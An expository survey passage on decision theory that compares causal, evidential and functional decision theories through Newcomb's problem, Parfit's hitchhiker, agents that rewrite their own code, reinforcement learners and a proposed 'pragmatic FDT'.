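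An EDT follower who could commit to a whole plan in advance would look, take the box for free and earn as much as the CDT follower. Wells replies that this would be a different problem, and that the CDT follower does well without being able to commit in advance. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed disputes Wells's result. He argues that Wells's example could describe four different problems, and that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each.

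Even if Wells is right, the case doesn't count against every evidential theory. Updateless EDT would plan to look and take the box for free, because its choice of plan gives no evidence about the coin. The loss comes from re-evaluating the choice after seeing the light.

In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives another case in which EDT followers predictably do worse, but doubts that such cases show much. For almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some problems. Unless one theory does at least as well as the other in every fair problem, ranking them overall would require giving some problems more weight than others.

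The blog post *Splitting Decision Theories* proposes collecting all the problems on which two theories disagree and comparing how well their followers do. The commenter Caspar42 replied that people disagree about how to score even a single problem, because causal decision theorists regard two-boxing as the successful choice in Newcomb's problem. Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in the post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives…*, suspects that agreeing on a measure of performance is about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory.

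For example, Gallow proposes in *Riches and Rationality*, through a fictional two-boxer called Chloe, that the sign of rationality is the wealth people *create* in the long run, not the wealth they have. One natural way to measure this is by how much each person's choice adds to what they would otherwise have had. In the gene population, the one-boxers have $799,000 more on average, but each two-boxer's choice has added $1,000 and the one-boxers' choices have added nothing. Two-boxers will find this measure sensible, but a one-boxer who thinks rational agents should end up rich has no reason to adopt it.

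## Does it matter when and how the agent acquired its procedure?

In the gene example, an experimenter decided which procedure each agent would use. Some agents could decide this for themselves. A program may be able to edit its own code, and a person can sometimes make a commitment they can't go back on. An agent that follows CDT has good reason to change its procedure before the predictor examines it, but not afterwards.

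### Rewriting before and after the scan

Suppose an agent that follows CDT will choose between Newcomb's boxes at noon. At nine o'clock the predictor will scan the agent's procedure and forecast, with 99% accuracy, what that procedure will choose. The agent knows this. By CDT's calculation, the expected payoffs are:

| Time of the decision | Become a one-boxer | Stay a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight o'clock, before the scan | $990,000 | $11,000 |
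| Ten o'clock, after the scan | $10,000 | $11,000 |

At eight, becoming a one-boxer makes the predictor likely to fill the opaque box, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to do it. At ten, the contents no longer depend on anything the agent does. An agent that was still a two-boxer at nine should think the box has a 1% chance of being full, and becoming a one-boxer at ten would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

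In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess divides the two stages at the moment the predictor gets its information, which may be well before it makes the forecast. If the predictor copied the agent's code at seven but didn't study it until eleven, then according to CDT, rewriting the code at eight is too late to affect the forecast.

The procedure the agent installs at eight must also not change itself back later. If it still used CDT to decide about rewrites, it would change back at ten to gain the extra $1,000, and a good predictor would foresee this.

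*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a similar case with copies. An agent can rewrite itself at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. Each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma at time 4. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. At time 1, CDT favours rewriting to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. At time 3, CDT favours defecting for the same reason as in the twin dilemma, so neither copy rewrites itself and both get 1. The agent has the same preferences and decision theory at both times, but a rewrite at time 3 affects only one player instead of both.

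### Son of CDT

A CDT agent that expects to meet many predictors would do better to install one general procedure than to rewrite itself for each of them. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would choose a procedure that always takes the action that would have had the best effects if settled at the moment of rewriting. The resulting agent is usually called "son of CDT". According to Arbital's entry *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would do.

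Suppose the agent rewrote itself at eight and then meets two predictors, each right 99% of the time. One scanned it at nine. The other studied its code as it stood at seven, and worked out that the agent would rewrite itself and how the rewritten agent would choose. The rewritten agent takes one box from the first predictor and averages $990,000. It takes both boxes from the second and averages $11,000, although it knows the two predictors are equally accurate. If it builds further agents, they will make the same distinction between what predictors learned before eight and what they learned later.

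A defender of CDT can say that this is correct, because the agent's influence over its successors' predictors began at eight. Soares and Fallenstein object that anyone who has the agent's original code can exploit it. In their retro blackmail case, the researcher demands $100 million and threatens damage of $150 million. They calculate that a CDT agent might pay $49 million to *avoid* a patch that would make it refuse such demands, because it expects the same blackmail with or without the patch. (Barnett, as we saw, thinks a causal theory can avoid this by treating the original code as the thing chosen.)

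The best successor also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that follow the rule of choosing the alphabetically first option. A CDT agent that expected to meet only such predictors would adopt the rule. This wouldn't show that the rule is rational, so we can't find the right theory of choice just by asking what a CDT agent would turn itself into.

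Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example that looks less contrived, called "Newcomb's Revenge". A demon predicts what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem usually get $1,000 and the others usually get $1,001,000. If both predictors are 99% accurate, being a one-boxer gains $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. Being a one-boxer is therefore worthwhile only if at least slightly more than half of these encounters are Newcomb's problem.

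Schwarz sees no reason to think that either is more common. A commenter replied that people often reward others for being trustworthy and hardly ever for being willing to take advantage of them. This is plausible for everyday life. It is also a better reply than calling the demon unfair, because an agent deciding what to become has to consider every predictor it is likely to meet, even if a comparison of theories should exclude that predictor.

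### From a good rewrite to a good choice

Even if it is good to have become a one-boxer, it doesn't follow that an agent in front of the boxes should take only one. In the graph for the nine o'clock scan, the procedure influences the payoff in two ways:

```
procedure at nine  --->  prediction  --->  contents
        |                                      |
        v                                      v
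     choice  --------------------------->   payoff
```

The argument's premise compares the expected payoffs of setting the procedure, which are $990,000 with do(procedure = one box) and $11,000 with do(procedure = both boxes). Its conclusion is about setting the choice, but changing only the choice to one box leaves the contents as they were and lowers the payoff by $1,000. The argument therefore uses the payoffs of setting the procedure to support a conclusion about setting the choice. Both calculations are correct for this graph, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the first one should guide the choice.

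Some writers do try to explain it. Spohn holds that the agent is still settling its decision situation when it deliberates. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an "argument from precommitment", which says that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had committed. This states the missing premise, which causal decision theorists deny. Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument's force comes from the greater utility of agents who act this way, so it relies on the disputed idea that such success is evidence of rationality.

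They also describe a thought experiment in which someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. One is to take one box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The other is to refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would eagerly accept the first and reject the second. This is good evidence that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards, because a commitment can affect the prediction but not the lesion. It doesn't show that an agent who never made the first commitment should act as if it had.

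Yudkowsky and Soares object that the right theory of rationality should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it for future problems. They report that Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) points out that a good theory can sometimes recommend against itself. For example, an agent may know that a coin landed heads but expect to have forgotten this when it has to bet. It would rather bet on heads whatever its theory recommends later, but this doesn't count against the theory. Meacham finds, however, that EDT and CDT can each recommend against themselves even to agents with reliable memories and stable preferences, and he counts this against both.

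### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's case of a person stranded in the desert, usually called "Parfit's hitchhiker", many people find it natural to keep acting on an earlier plan. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers the agent a ride to the city in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying, and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

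As before, followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money once they were in the city, so they can't honestly promise to pay if they know this about themselves. Suppose the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises:

| Agent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Will pay, and knows it | 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990 |
| Won't pay, and knows it | 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000 |
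| Won't pay, but sincerely expects to | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000 |

The third agent does best because the driver detects lies and this agent isn't lying. If the driver instead predicted whether the agent would actually pay, the third agent would do as badly as the second. So even this familiar story favours paying only if agents know what they will do, or if the driver can predict what they will do even when their own beliefs about it are wrong.

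Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hitchhiker's choice equivalent to transparent Newcomb, since in both cases the agent already has the large benefit and is deciding whether to give up $1,000. They suggest that people may be more willing to pay the driver because refusing means betraying someone who saved their life. A reply in the comments on Schwarz's essay points out that real people care about things like integrity and reputation. If breaking the promise would bother an agent more than losing $1,000, CDT itself recommends paying, and the agent can promise honestly. To test the theories, we have to assume that the agent cares only about survival and money, and then it is less obvious that paying is rational.

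### Binding and dispositions

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in 2004 by blaming such losses on the agent's inability to bind itself. If a hitchhiker who follows CDT could irrevocably commit to paying while still in the desert, they would, and the driver would take them to the city. The underlying idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

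The principle helps EDT more than CDT. In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT follower always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them gains more and a losing bet loses less. It can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a CDT follower bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT follower who could bind itself beforehand would also bet on the Yankees. But binding doesn't help a CDT follower in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

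Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. It doesn't help the hitchhiker in the city to hear that a theory would have worked well for someone with options the hitchhiker never had. Meacham instead describes "cohesive" decision theory, which tells agents to do what they *would* have bound themselves to do. It ranks complete strategies by

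CoEU(*s*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*)

where *s* is a strategy covering every decision the agent might face, and the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*. The factor *ic*(*w* : *s*) is the agent's initial credence in *w*, supposing that it follows *s*, and *iu*(*w*) is the initial utility of *w*. The supposition can be evidential or causal. In the city, the agent looks up what the best strategy prescribes there, and pays.

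A natural objection is that the agent should use its current beliefs, since it now knows that it has been rescued. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory's idea of what is reasonable, which is the point in dispute. That is fair, but it gives no reason to adopt the cohesive theory. For that, Meacham relies on the theory's verdicts about cases. Meacham also thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent happened to have, and prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence.

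In a 1994 article, David Gauthier also argued for deciding by policies instead of single acts. Meacham says that proposals like Gauthier's require some earlier plan or commitment, whereas the cohesive theory doesn't. The hitchhiker can plan to pay while the plan can still affect the driver, and then carry it out by paying in the city. But someone who first hears of Newcomb's boxes after the prediction has no plan to carry out, so Gauthier's approach gives that person less reason to take one box.

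### A general commitment

A more modest defence of updateless theories gives up the claim that paying is the rational choice in the city. On this view, the theories describe a general commitment that people should make as early as they can, to do from then on whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment before going into the desert will pay in the city because they have become a person who keeps to it. Paying does not have to influence the past, because the commitment came earlier and could affect the driver.

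This argument avoids the error about interventions, since the agent really did change its procedure before the driver judged it. Causal decision theorists can accept all of it. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves. But he says that a bound agent who takes one box is only executing an earlier plan, not *deciding* to take it. So on his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing, although nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

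The commitment has the same limitation as son of CDT. A causal argument for making it today gives no reason to apply it to predictors who finished gathering their information yesterday. A defender can answer that nobody has studied people closely enough to foresee whether they would make this commitment, so the gap hardly matters for humans. This seems right, but it is less reassuring for a program whose original code someone has kept. It is also an empirical question whether people could keep the commitment when doing so requires an extreme sacrifice.

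### What reinforcement learning teaches

Many agents acquire their procedure by learning from rewards rather than by choosing it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their acts. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. On careful days, the car then has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

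Their learners estimate the reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate, while still trying the others occasionally. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability *p* with which the learner's policy takes one box:

| Act | Reward with probability *p* | Reward with probability 1 − *p* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
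| Both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10*p* + 5 |

A policy of taking one box with probability *p* earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But whatever *p* is, the learner gets 5 more on the occasions when it takes both boxes. It therefore shifts towards two-boxing, although each shift lowers its average reward. If it settles on a policy, it will be to take both boxes every time, which earns 5.

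Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy is "ratifiable" if every act it might choose has the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. If a learner's reward estimates become accurate and it eventually picks only the acts with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring too soon may get stuck on one-boxing, but only because it hasn't tried two-boxing enough to learn that two-boxing pays more.

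The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy, not to the particular act. If it instead forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing 5.1, so the same kind of learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, in which rewards depend only on the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners learned the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. Its conclusion stresses that what the agents learn depends crucially on what the experimenter rewards and how.

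Learners may also fail to settle on any policy. In "Death in Damascus", a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. Bell and colleagues put a learner in the man's place, with a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. When the learner favours one city, the other becomes safer. Only an even mixture is ratifiable, but a learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimated value can't mix evenly, so it never converges.

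Learners that shift their probabilities more smoothly can do better. When Bell and colleagues raised the reward for dying in Aleppo to 5, such learners reliably reached the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture of the three acts, and learning pushes the agent away from it. The researchers suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In their simulations, some learners kept switching between the three acts in longer and longer cycles.

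The two-boxing learners didn't start with CDT or any belief about causes, but came to two-box because they compared acts while their policy stayed almost the same. Learners that assign values to whole policies, which Bell and colleagues describe as the more common subject of earlier research, converge on the policy with the highest expected utility as EDT calculates it. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that can simulate the learner and respond to what it would do. They argue that learners need to reflect on themselves to do well on average across many such environments, because doing well usually requires paying attention to whatever the rewards are based on.

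*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that followers of both CDT and EDT fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. This is too sweeping, at least for CDT, because its followers can accept that their policy influenced the prediction and still take both boxes.

### What selection favours

Evolution can favour one-boxing where learning favours two-boxing, because selection acts on whole agents. In the learners' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns 10 and an agent that always takes both earns 5. If agents have fixed policies and those with higher rewards leave more descendants, one-boxers take over the population.

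Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model the problem as a game between a population of predictors and a population of agents. Each predictor meets a random agent and forecasts its choice by observing its type. Agents of one type consider their own predictability when calculating expected utility, and take one box. Agents of the other type ignore it and take both. Evolution favours the first type, provided that predictors can tell the types apart. Albert and Heiner's causal analysis shows that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation, because an agent's type exists before the prediction and so can influence both the prediction and the choice.

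Their result explains how one-boxers could become common, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational for someone already facing the boxes. It also depends on predictors observing the type that evolution is selecting. In the earlier example, the predictor tests for a gene, half the agents are one-boxers, and most one-boxers lack the gene. Suppose children inherit their parent's genetic status and habit of taking one box or two, and agents have children in proportion to their winnings.

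After one generation, one-boxers make up about 90% of the population, because most of their parents lacked the gene and won the million. But by then almost nobody has the gene. Among agents without it, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers, so they have 0.1% more children in each generation and outnumber the one-boxers after about 2,200 generations. If the predictor instead scans the habit itself with 99% accuracy, two-boxers fall from half the population to about 1% in one generation, and they never recover.

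## When do two processes count as running the same procedure?

A gene test and a scan of an agent's habits can predict its choice equally well, yet one-boxers prospered in the long run only under the scan. A theory that recommends taking one box for the scan and both for the gene test has to explain how the two differ. Barnett's explanation is that the scan responds causally to the agent's policy. In FDT, the explanation is that the agent and a good predictor work out the same thing, as two calculators do when given the same sum. FDT's explanation yields advice only if we can tell when two physical processes are carrying out the same procedure.

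### What a logical node adds

FDT's answer comes from timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010 with a puzzle about calculators. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are sure they will multiply correctly, but you haven't worked out the answer. A reliable source tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You should give each number a 50% chance and be certain that the two screens will agree.

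An ordinary causal graph can't represent these beliefs. A common cause, such as a shared factory, makes the two calculators correlated only for someone who doesn't already know its effects on each, and you have seen everything the factory did to both. By the causal Markov condition, the graph then makes the screens independent, with a 50% chance of disagreeing. A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

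The remedy is to add a variable for the product itself:

Mongolia's screen ← 678 × 987 → Neptune's screen

This is a logical node, which represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, so someone who could see every implication of what they knew wouldn't need it. Yudkowsky says he is not suggesting that numbers physically affect the screens.

Suppose that instead of the calculators we have Andy, a program that someone copies at seven o'clock. The predictor runs the copy, fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box, and lets Andy choose at eight. Suppose also that Andy knows his complete state at seven but hasn't worked out what he will do, and thinks the two choices equally likely. If the graph contains only physical causes, he learns nothing more about the copy's choice from his own. Even under EDT, taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If Andy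 doesn't know his state at seven, the predisposition graph applies again, and EDT favours one box while CDT favours both. So a physical common cause doesn't make CDT favour one box in either case.

If the graph has a logical node for the output of Andy's computation, setting that node to "one box" sets both choices. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. TDT conditions on the node and FDT intervenes on it, but this makes no difference here because nothing in the graph causes the node.

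A logical node can also connect processes with no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding a working calculator on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They call its relation to our calculators "subjunctive dependence", and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Levinstein and Soares, describes such agreement as having logical rather than causal reasons. The colors of two pink calculators don't have this relation, since buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

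Adding logical nodes doesn't remove the question of how an agent got its procedure. In a version of the smoking problem that Yudkowsky prefers, a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, which protects against them:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose the gene makes its carriers use a different decision procedure from everyone else. In Yudkowsky's graph, the gene influences which computation a person carries out but not what that computation outputs. If the carriers' procedure recommended avoiding gum, they would still have the gene, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%. TDT therefore recommends chewing gum. But this verdict relies on an ordinary causal arrow from the gene to the choice of procedure, as well as on the logical node.

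### Calculators with opposite signs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people there read a number with a minus sign as positive and one without as negative, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. The machine is physically the same in both cases. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how someone chose to read the predictor's outputs.

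Accepting every possible interpretation of a process makes the problem worse, because a single process would then be running a great many algorithms at once. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might by chance match the agent's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

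A reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, thinks the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and suggests using David Chalmers's account of computation. On that account, a system carries out a computation if the causal relations among its parts mirror the computation's steps, including the steps it would take on other inputs. This rules out many accidental matches. It also requires causal facts about the agent and the predictor before we can draw a logical node between them.

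Most predictors don't run an exact copy of anyone, so even a clear test of sameness wouldn't cover them. Bentham's Bulldog asks what a merely similar algorithm would output if yours had a different output, and thinks the question has no answer. Using the correlation between the two outputs doesn't solve the problem, because it would turn FDT into updateless EDT, which favours taking one box even for the gene test. Counting only correlations with other algorithms fails too, because a simple program could check people for the gene.

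Yudkowsky had met the same difficulty in 2010. The two calculations can share a node if a shortcut provably gives Andy's answer, just as Gauss's shortcut gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the prediction is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and gives it an error rate, but calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". One reason for pointing the arrow that way is that changing Andy's computation would change the simulation, but not vice versa. This reason concerns the effects of intervening on each, which is what ordinary causal arrows describe.

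### Where does the verdict jump?

A predictor may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill's examples include one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and one who paints the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle not to pick it up. On its most natural reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes when facing such predictors, as it did in Neal's town. Abram Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. That is fairer to people who one-box because one-boxers are rich than to those who one-box because they think their reasoning determines the prediction.

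MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a statistical sign from a prediction. Suppose a physical condition makes people one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes, without anyone predicting anything. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone looks for the condition and fills the opaque boxes of people who have it. If that person understands what they are doing well enough, FDT should presumably recommend taking only the opaque box. As the person's understanding increases, the recommendation must switch at some point. It must also switch at some point if the physical condition itself gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor.

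Any theory that chooses between two acts has to switch from one to the other somewhere. EDT switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, where the two acts are worth almost the same. FDT's switch looks worse, because a tiny physical change could apparently cause a large jump in their relative value. If half of all agents are one-boxers, then under FDT one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing when the prediction rests on a mere sign of the agent's choice, and $979,000 more when a 99% accurate predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

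The jump disappears if the connection comes in degrees. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability *w* and otherwise goes by nationality. One-boxing is better when

0.98*w* × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which requires *w* to be above about 0.1%, and at that point the two acts are worth the same. This works for a predictor who sometimes simulates people and sometimes checks their passports. It doesn't help with a single process that slowly turns into a predictor, unless we can say what it means to run someone's algorithm *partly*.

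### Why suppose that mathematics is different?

In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function output "one box" and what would happen if it output "both". A function's output is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions is impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box here". Some possible agents choose one box, so this supposition is possible.

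Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor examined the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This is right if the imagined change comes after the examination. But if the agent imagines having had a different function all along, it is making an ordinary causal supposition about an earlier time, and under that supposition the predictor would have examined the different function.

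Schwarz's alternative gives up FDT's ability to cover an agent built separately to the same design, such as the second of the two students' agents in Barnett's example. Supposing that *I* am a cooperator implies nothing about that agent, whereas supposing that our shared function outputs "cooperate" covers both of us. FDT's breadth also leads to Schwarz's strangest case, in which someone knows that having children would make his life miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although his father's choice is long past.

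A commenter objected that the story leads to a regress, because each father would need a father who had made the same choice for the same reason. Schwarz answered that the match between father and son is only likely in this case, not guaranteed. That makes the story possible, and it is hard to see what the son gains by following FDT.

Impossible suppositions also have technical problems. In mathematics, anything can be derived from a false assumption, as in proofs by contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned that way, they would conclude both that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty and that it would leave the box full. Schwarz argues that their beliefs would also violate the usual laws of probability, since they would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether changing FDT's output for one problem would change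 its outputs for others. If it would, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may be true, and an agent needs to answer only a narrow question about its predictor. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do, but weaker for one that has read the literature and is almost certain that FDT recommends one box. That agent has to reason about something it believes is mathematically false.

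Yudkowsky replies that CDT is in a worse position, because a CDT agent that knows about the simulation imagines taking one box while the copy takes both, and so imagines one computation giving two answers. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. When a causal decision theorist considers one-boxing, the imagined agent's decision function outputs "one box". If the predictor is fallible, the imagined world is one in which it made a mistake. If the copy can't fail, the imagined agent must differ from the one that was copied, and a causal decision theorist has to accept that small departure from the facts.

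### How could anyone find out?

Even if we accept logical nodes and impossible suppositions, an FDT agent still needs a graph showing what depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. They acknowledge that the two cases are unequal, because Judea Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observations and experiments, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

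Observing real agents doesn't help, because the theories disagree about choices that nobody made. Yudkowsky concludes that EDT, CDT and TDT are all "eternally unfalsifiable" in this sense. Experiments on machines don't settle the question either. We can test for a correlation by giving two machines the same inputs and comparing their outputs, and for a causal connection by editing one machine and seeing whether the other changes. But we can't edit the mathematical function that both compute. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, leaves this problem to others.

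### Pragmatic FDT

A defender of FDT responded to these criticisms in 2026 with a variant called "pragmatic FDT", or p-FDT. It doesn't define when two algorithms are the same, and asks only whether an agent can find a useful translation between its own behaviour and that of something else. Let *f* be the function from the agent's inputs to its outputs, and *g* the corresponding function for another process. The two match if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

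*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

In words, we can get *g*'s answer by translating its input into the agent's terms, applying *f*, and translating the result back. MacAskill's calculators match, because φ only has to add or remove a minus sign. The relabelling can be partial. To play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect. It then decides in four steps:

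1. Work out CDT's choice and its expected utility, as a baseline.
2. Look for relabellings that probably hold between its decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each, find the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also sets the matching process. Weight the result by the probability that the relabelling holds, and use the causal baseline for the remaining probability.
4. Adopt the best policy found if it beats the baseline, and otherwise follow CDT.

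The economy doesn't count as running the same procedure as a person's brain, because nobody has found a relabelling between the two that the person could benefit from. This is a good practical answer to MacAskill's objection that arbitrary readings would make FDT's advice arbitrary. An agent that can't find or check such a relabelling follows CDT.

Applying the last step literally causes a problem. Suppose a p-FDT agent is sure that it will take one box and faces a simulator that is 99% accurate. By the third step, one-boxing is worth $990,000. But the agent thinks the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so the baseline for taking both boxes is $991,000. Because one-boxing doesn't beat that baseline, the agent falls back on two-boxing, which makes the box probably empty. The obvious fix is to evaluate *both* acts on the assumption that the match holds, which makes two-boxing worth only $11,000.

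### From the gene to the simulator

The proposal embraces the jumps that worried MacAskill, on the grounds that the advice should change wherever a usable match appears or disappears:

| Predictor | Usable match | p-FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time | None | Both |
| Looks up nationality | None | Both |
| Judges people shrewdly by instinct | Partial | Usually both |
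| Simulates the agent | Agent's decision and simulated decision | One box |
| Simulates an agent that can detect simulation | The same, but the inputs differ | One box if simulated, both if real |

On this view, Scots who keep one-boxing for the predictor in the second row are making a mistake. Once they see how the predictor works, they can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor will then be wrong about them, so Scots who follow p-FDT can't face a calibrated version of the problem in which nationality remains a reliable guide to what they choose.

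The human judge is the hardest case. The agent would like to convey that it will one-box for anyone sharp enough to notice and two-box for everyone else, but this is difficult to communicate, so according to the proposal, it will usually take both boxes and the judge will usually foresee this. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the four steps. If a judge can read people's decisions with even 60% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000. Two-boxing is better only if the judge responds almost entirely to something the agent's decision doesn't affect, such as an honest face. To tell which is true, we need to know what the judge is reacting to.

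In the last row, the simulation and the real agent receive different inputs and respond differently, so the predictor's forecast is wrong and the agent gets $1,001,000. If we stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate about everyone, we therefore either rule this agent out or assume that it can't tell whether it is in a simulation.

### Does checking for a match replace a causal model?

Pragmatic FDT needs causal information about the predictor, although it doesn't need a general theory of impossible worlds. Its baseline is CDT's choice, which already requires a causal graph. It also has to reject the gene test. The gene's presence matches the agent's choice 99.9% of the time, so a relabelling that pairs "two boxes" with "has the gene" would look excellent if we compared only the results. Pragmatic FDT rejects this relabelling because we would need to see the gene change with the agent's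 decision, and it recommends randomised trials to find out whether a predictor is tracking people's decisions or just a gene.

Like the trial that MacDermott and colleagues propose for updateless CDT, this would test whether the procedure causally affects the prediction. If the predictions vary with the assigned procedures, Barnett's causal theory can recommend taking one box for the same reason, without relabelling.

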